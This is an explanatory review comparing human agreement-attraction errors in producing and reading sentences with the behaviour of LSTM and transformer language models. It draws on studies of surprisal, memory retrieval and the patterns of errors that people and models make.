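In the repeat-and-complete task from Bock and Miller, a plural noun after a singular subject, as in "the key to the cabinets", causes far more errors than a singular noun after a plural subject. One explanation is that plural nouns carry a mark that can spread to the whole subject phrase, while singular nouns, as the default, carry none. *Number Attraction in Pronoun Production* (2024) describes attraction as reliable across many languages, although one group of researchers found almost none in Czech.

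Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, summarise several other findings from this task.

| What varied | Sentence beginnings | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Type of phrase | The demo tape from the popular rock singers / that promoted the rock singers | Made more errors after the prepositional phrase |
| Depth in the tree | The threat to the presidents of the company / to the president of the companies | Made more errors when the first of the two nouns was plural |
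| Order | The boy or the girls / the boys or the girl | Used more plural verbs when the plural noun came last |
| Meaning | The gang on the motorcycles / near the motorcycles | Used more plural verbs after "on" |

The 2002 result on depth from Franck and colleagues is good evidence that people use sentence structure. "Presidents" is further from the verb than "company" in the sentence but closer in the tree, because "of the company" is part of the phrase headed by "presidents". Word order matters too. "The boy" and "the girls" are equally high in the tree on the usual analysis, yet the nearer one has more influence. With "on", people probably imagine each gang member on a separate motorcycle, which makes the gang plural in meaning.

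Errors are uncommon even in the harder conditions. The error rate stayed below 15 percent in the experiment with the demo tape and ranged from about 1.3 to 9.6 percent in the experiment with the threat.

Attraction also affects reading. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word, and a longer pause indicates a harder word. An ungrammatical verb normally slows them down. Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009) found in *Agreement attraction in comprehension* that this slowdown was smaller when another noun matched the verb in number. People read "were" faster in "the key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "the key to the cabinet were rusty".

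Wagers and colleagues attribute this to how people retrieve words from memory. When readers reach a verb, they search their memory for a noun with the right features. For "were", the noun should have two features: it is a subject, and it is plural.

| Sentence | What "key" matches | What the other noun matches |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet were | subject | nothing |
| The key to the cabinets were | subject | plural |
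| The key to the cabinets was | subject and singular | nothing |

In the second sentence, both nouns partly match, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the error. In the third, "key" matches completely, so the attractor should not interfere. Wagers and colleagues did find attraction in ungrammatical sentences but not in grammatical ones. This counts against the idea that people store the wrong number for the subject before they reach the verb. If they did, they would have trouble with a correct "was" as often as they missed an incorrect "were". However, *An ERP Study on Attraction Effects in Advanced L2 Learners* cites two earlier groups who found that plural attractors slowed people down in grammatical sentences too.

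### Italian speakers and the LSTM

Gulordava and colleagues gave their complete Italian test, with 119 original sentences and 1,071 nonce versions made of random words, to native speakers recruited online. Participants read each sentence up to the word under test and chose the more plausible of its singular and plural forms. The researchers added an equal number of filler sentences to disguise the purpose and excluded anyone who got more than 20 percent of the fillers wrong. They collected an average of 9.5 judgments per test sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent, with people before the slash and the LSTM after it.

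| Italian construction | Original sentences | Original | Nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight constructions | 119 | 94.5 / 92.1 | 88.4 / 85.5 |
| Noun and verb, with a relative clause or participle phrase between them | 27 | 97.0 / 93.3 | 92.3 / 92.5 |
| Two verbs joined by a conjunction | 18 | 94.0 / 83.3 | 86.8 / 78.5 |
| Noun and participle, with a prepositional phrase between them | 18 | 87.1 / 77.8 | 73.4 / 71.1 |
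| Noun and adjective, with a prepositional phrase and adverb between them | 13 | 91.5 / 98.5 | 79.4 / 76.9 |

The LSTM's accuracy was less than 3 percentage points below people's on both kinds of sentence. The LSTM and people both became less accurate as the number of attractors rose from zero to two, especially on nonce sentences.

The scoring favours the LSTM a little. If eight of nine people choose the right form, the human score for that sentence is 89 percent, but the LSTM scores 100 percent whenever it gives the right form a higher probability than the wrong one, however small the difference.

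Gulordava and colleagues also tested whether people and the LSTM found the same sentences hard. For each sentence, they subtracted the number of wrong human choices from the number of right ones, and compared the result with the difference in log probability between the right and wrong forms. The correlation was significant for the originals (p < 0.05) and the nonce sentences (p < 0.001). They don't report its size, but with 1,071 sentences, a correlation of about 0.1 would be enough for p < 0.001.

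Some of the overlap comes from ambiguous sentences. In the nonce phrase "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale" ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), both people and the LSTM preferred the plural "pedonali", which gives "orchard of truly pedestrian rules". That phrase is also grammatical, so preferring it is hardly a mistake.

### The same English sentences for people and networks

Linzen and Leonard compared the models with people more closely, using the sentences about the demo tape. They recruited 384 people online to read the beginnings of sentences and choose between "is" and "are". One group saw each word for a quarter of a second, and another revealed the words at their own pace. Both groups had 1.5 seconds to answer. A third group saw the whole beginning at once and had no time limit.

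The pattern of errors was much the same in all three groups, although the researchers had thought time pressure might push people towards the kind of shortcuts networks use. People with unlimited time made only moderately fewer errors.

Like people, the networks that Linzen and Leonard trained on number prediction made more errors when there was an attractor, and plural attractors increased errors more than singular ones did. But attractors in relative clauses were much harder for the networks than those in prepositional phrases, while for people they were slightly easier. The difference in people was statistically significant only in the self-paced group and in the combined results for singular subjects with plural attractors.

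In a second experiment, 122 people completed sentences that began with phrases such as "the bird that ate the worms near the trees", with each noun after "bird" either singular or plural. "Worms" alone caused about as many errors as "worms" and "trees" together, and "trees" had no significant effect of its own. In the networks, "trees" alone caused very few errors, "worms" alone caused more, and the two together caused the most.

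So "worms" was the stronger attractor for both people and networks. This could be because it is closer to the subject or because it comes right after the start of the relative clause. To separate these explanations, Linzen and Leonard tested the networks on reversed sentences, such as "the bird near the trees that eats the worms". The error rate more than doubled, and "trees" still didn't affect the networks' errors, even though it was now closer to the subject. The networks had therefore resembled people on the original sentences for a different reason. Linzen and Leonard didn't test people on the reversed sentences, so the evidence that closeness to the subject matters for people comes mainly from the experiment by Franck and colleagues.

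### Surprisal and reading time

A network trained only on verb number is a poor model of a person, who also has to learn the rest of the language. Arehalli and Linzen (2020) therefore used language models to simulate six human experiments in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*. They trained five LSTMs on the same text as Gulordava and colleagues, using the same network size.

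To compare a language model with people, they had to turn its probabilities into predictions about behaviour. For sentence completion after "the key to the cabinets", they used

P(error) = P(are) / (P(is) + P(are))

If "is" has a probability of 0.03 and "are" 0.02, the predicted error rate is 40 percent. The 2016 scoring would count no error, because "is" is more probable.

For reading, they used surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it:

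surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal. So if an attractor lowers the surprisal of an ungrammatical verb, the model predicts that people will read the verb faster.

In 2024, Arehalli and Linzen repeated the simulations with new LSTMs and the smallest version of GPT-2. The table shows which human findings the models reproduced. The last two findings come from reading experiments.

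| Human finding | LSTMs, 2020 | LSTMs, 2024 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attraction from a prepositional phrase than from a relative clause | Yes | No | No |
| More attraction from "presidents" than from "company" | Reversed | Reversed | Yes |
| More plural verbs after "the boy or the girls" than after "the boys or the girl" | Yes | Yes, but weaker | Yes, but weaker |
| More plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles" than after "near" | No | No | No |
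| More attraction from "who sat near the girls" than from "who sat the girls" | No | No | Yes |
| More attraction in ungrammatical than in grammatical sentences | Yes | Yes | No |

The match between LSTMs and people on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, found in 2020, looks fragile because it didn't recur in 2024, even in LSTMs trained only on the same Wikipedia text. LSTMs trained on about a million words of newspaper text showed the opposite pattern from people. Adding supertagging, which had improved accuracy in earlier experiments, didn't make the models more like people in the first two rows.

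Greater accuracy didn't guarantee a closer match to people either. The LSTMs' error rates on the demo tape sentences with an attractor were often above 50 percent. GPT-2's ranged from 1.2 to 7.7 percent, as low as people's or lower, but it didn't reproduce the difference between the two kinds of phrase.

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, had already used GPT-2 to study reading. In ungrammatical sentences, surprisal at the verb was lower when another noun matched the verb's number, and people also read the verb faster in such cases. GPT-2's attention was also more spread out when the sentence contained similar nouns. Ryu and Lewis connect this to the retrieval account because attention, like retrieval, compares the current position with stored words and draws most on the best matches. GPT-2 learns which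 features count by training on next-word prediction, whereas psychologists usually choose them by hand.

GPT-2 has many attention heads, so it can retrieve several things at once. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, tested a model with only one. The head learned to link verbs to their subjects without grammatical labels. Measures of retrieval difficulty based on its attention reproduced both the semantic and the syntactic interference that similar nouns had caused in a human experiment.

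### Eleven transformers and two constructions

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, March 2026) compared eleven transformers with the reading times from two of the experiments by Wagers and colleagues. The models came from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3 families, had up to 4 billion parameters, and all processed text from left to right.

In the first construction, the attractor was inside a prepositional phrase. In the second, the attractor was the noun modified by a relative clause, and the tested verb was inside that clause, so the attractor came before the subject instead of after it. The researchers tested both constructions with singular and plural subjects and with correct and incorrect verbs. People showed attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong. The table shows how surprisal at the verb changed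 when the attractor differed in number from the subject.

| Subject and verb | People's reading | Models, "the slogan on the posters was" | Models, "the marines who the officer wants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, correct | No effect | Almost no effect | Higher in some, lower in others |
| Singular, wrong | Faster | Lower in all 11, by 2.4 bits on average | Lower in most, but not in the XGLM models |
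| Plural, correct | No effect | No effect | Lower in 10 of 11 |
| Plural, wrong | No effect | Lower in 9 of 11, by 0.4 bits on average | Mixed, but lower on average |

With prepositional phrases, the models came close to the human pattern. A drop of 2.4 bits means the wrong verb became about five times as probable. The small effect with plural subjects and wrong verbs may not be a mistake, because few researchers have tested this condition and two groups found attraction in it when people produced sentences.

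With relative clauses, no model reproduced the human pattern. The most puzzling result came from grammatical sentences with plural subjects. Attraction should make "want" harder to read in "the marine who the officers want" than in "the marines who the officers want", because "marine" is singular. Ten of the models predicted the reverse. The average drop was 0.9 bits, about as large as the average effect in ungrammatical relative clauses, so this was not a tiny difference made significant by the number of measurements.

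Von der Malsburg and Padó considered whether the choice of verbs explained the mismatch between models and people. "Want" is harder to predict than "was", so the models' probabilities for it may be less reliable. If so, larger models should have matched people better, but the Gemma models, which include the largest one tested, deviated most. The GPT models matched people more closely. They were trained mainly on English, while the other families are multilingual, but this difference had no visible effect in sentences with prepositional phrases.

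Ryu and Lewis had already tested this relative clause construction with GPT-2, as had Arehalli and Linzen, although von der Malsburg and Padó describe it as untested in transformers. In the 2024 simulation, GPT-2 showed attraction in ungrammatical sentences with singular subjects but not in ungrammatical sentences overall. Testing only the condition in which people show attraction would therefore have made the model look more humanlike than it was.

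### What a shared error can and can't establish

Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that transformers may show attraction simply because their training text contains people's agreement errors. This is unlikely to explain the errors in Linzen and Leonard's study. Linzen and Leonard removed sentences from the training text if a parser found that the subject and verb didn't agree, but their networks still made attraction errors, and made more of them with plural attractors. Networks can therefore make such errors even when they learn from correct sentences. A language model trained on unfiltered text could make some errors this way and learn others from people's mistakes.

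The stronger attraction in ungrammatical sentences can also have more than one cause. Wagers and colleagues treat it as evidence that people retrieve the subject's number at the verb. LSTMs show a similar pattern, although Lakretz and colleagues found that an LSTM stores the subject's number and carries it forward to the verb. In 2024, Arehalli and Linzen concluded that some of the error must arise when the network turns its hidden state into word probabilities.

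The logarithm in surprisal may be enough to produce the difference. Suppose that an attractor shifts a probability of 0.005 from "was" to "were":

| Verb after a singular subject | Probability without attractor | Probability with attractor | Change in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| was (correct) | 0.100 | 0.095 | +0.07 bits |
| were (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.006 | −2.58 bits |

The same shift barely changes the probability of the correct verb but makes the wrong one six times as probable. Slight uncertainty about the subject's number could therefore produce the human-like pattern without any search of memory. Under the storage account of human reading, a person sometimes has the wrong number and sometimes the right one, so slowdowns and speed-ups would be equally common.

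Human errors don't excuse a network's errors either, since people can break a rule they know. Schlueter, Parker and Lau (2019), in *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation*, used adjectives that suited either the subject or the attractor to find out which noun readers took as the subject. The readers showed the usual attraction at the verb, but they seldom mistook the attractor for the subject, even when they overlooked the wrong verb.

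People and networks with similar error rates can also differ in how consistently they make mistakes. When a singular subject came before a plural attractor in a relative clause, as in "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers", people chose the wrong verb 22.6 percent of the time, and the larger of Linzen and Leonard's networks had an error rate of 24 percent. A person who chooses "are" one time in five would usually get the same sentence right on another try, but a network that gets a sentence wrong will get it wrong every time, because it always gives the same answer to the same sentence.
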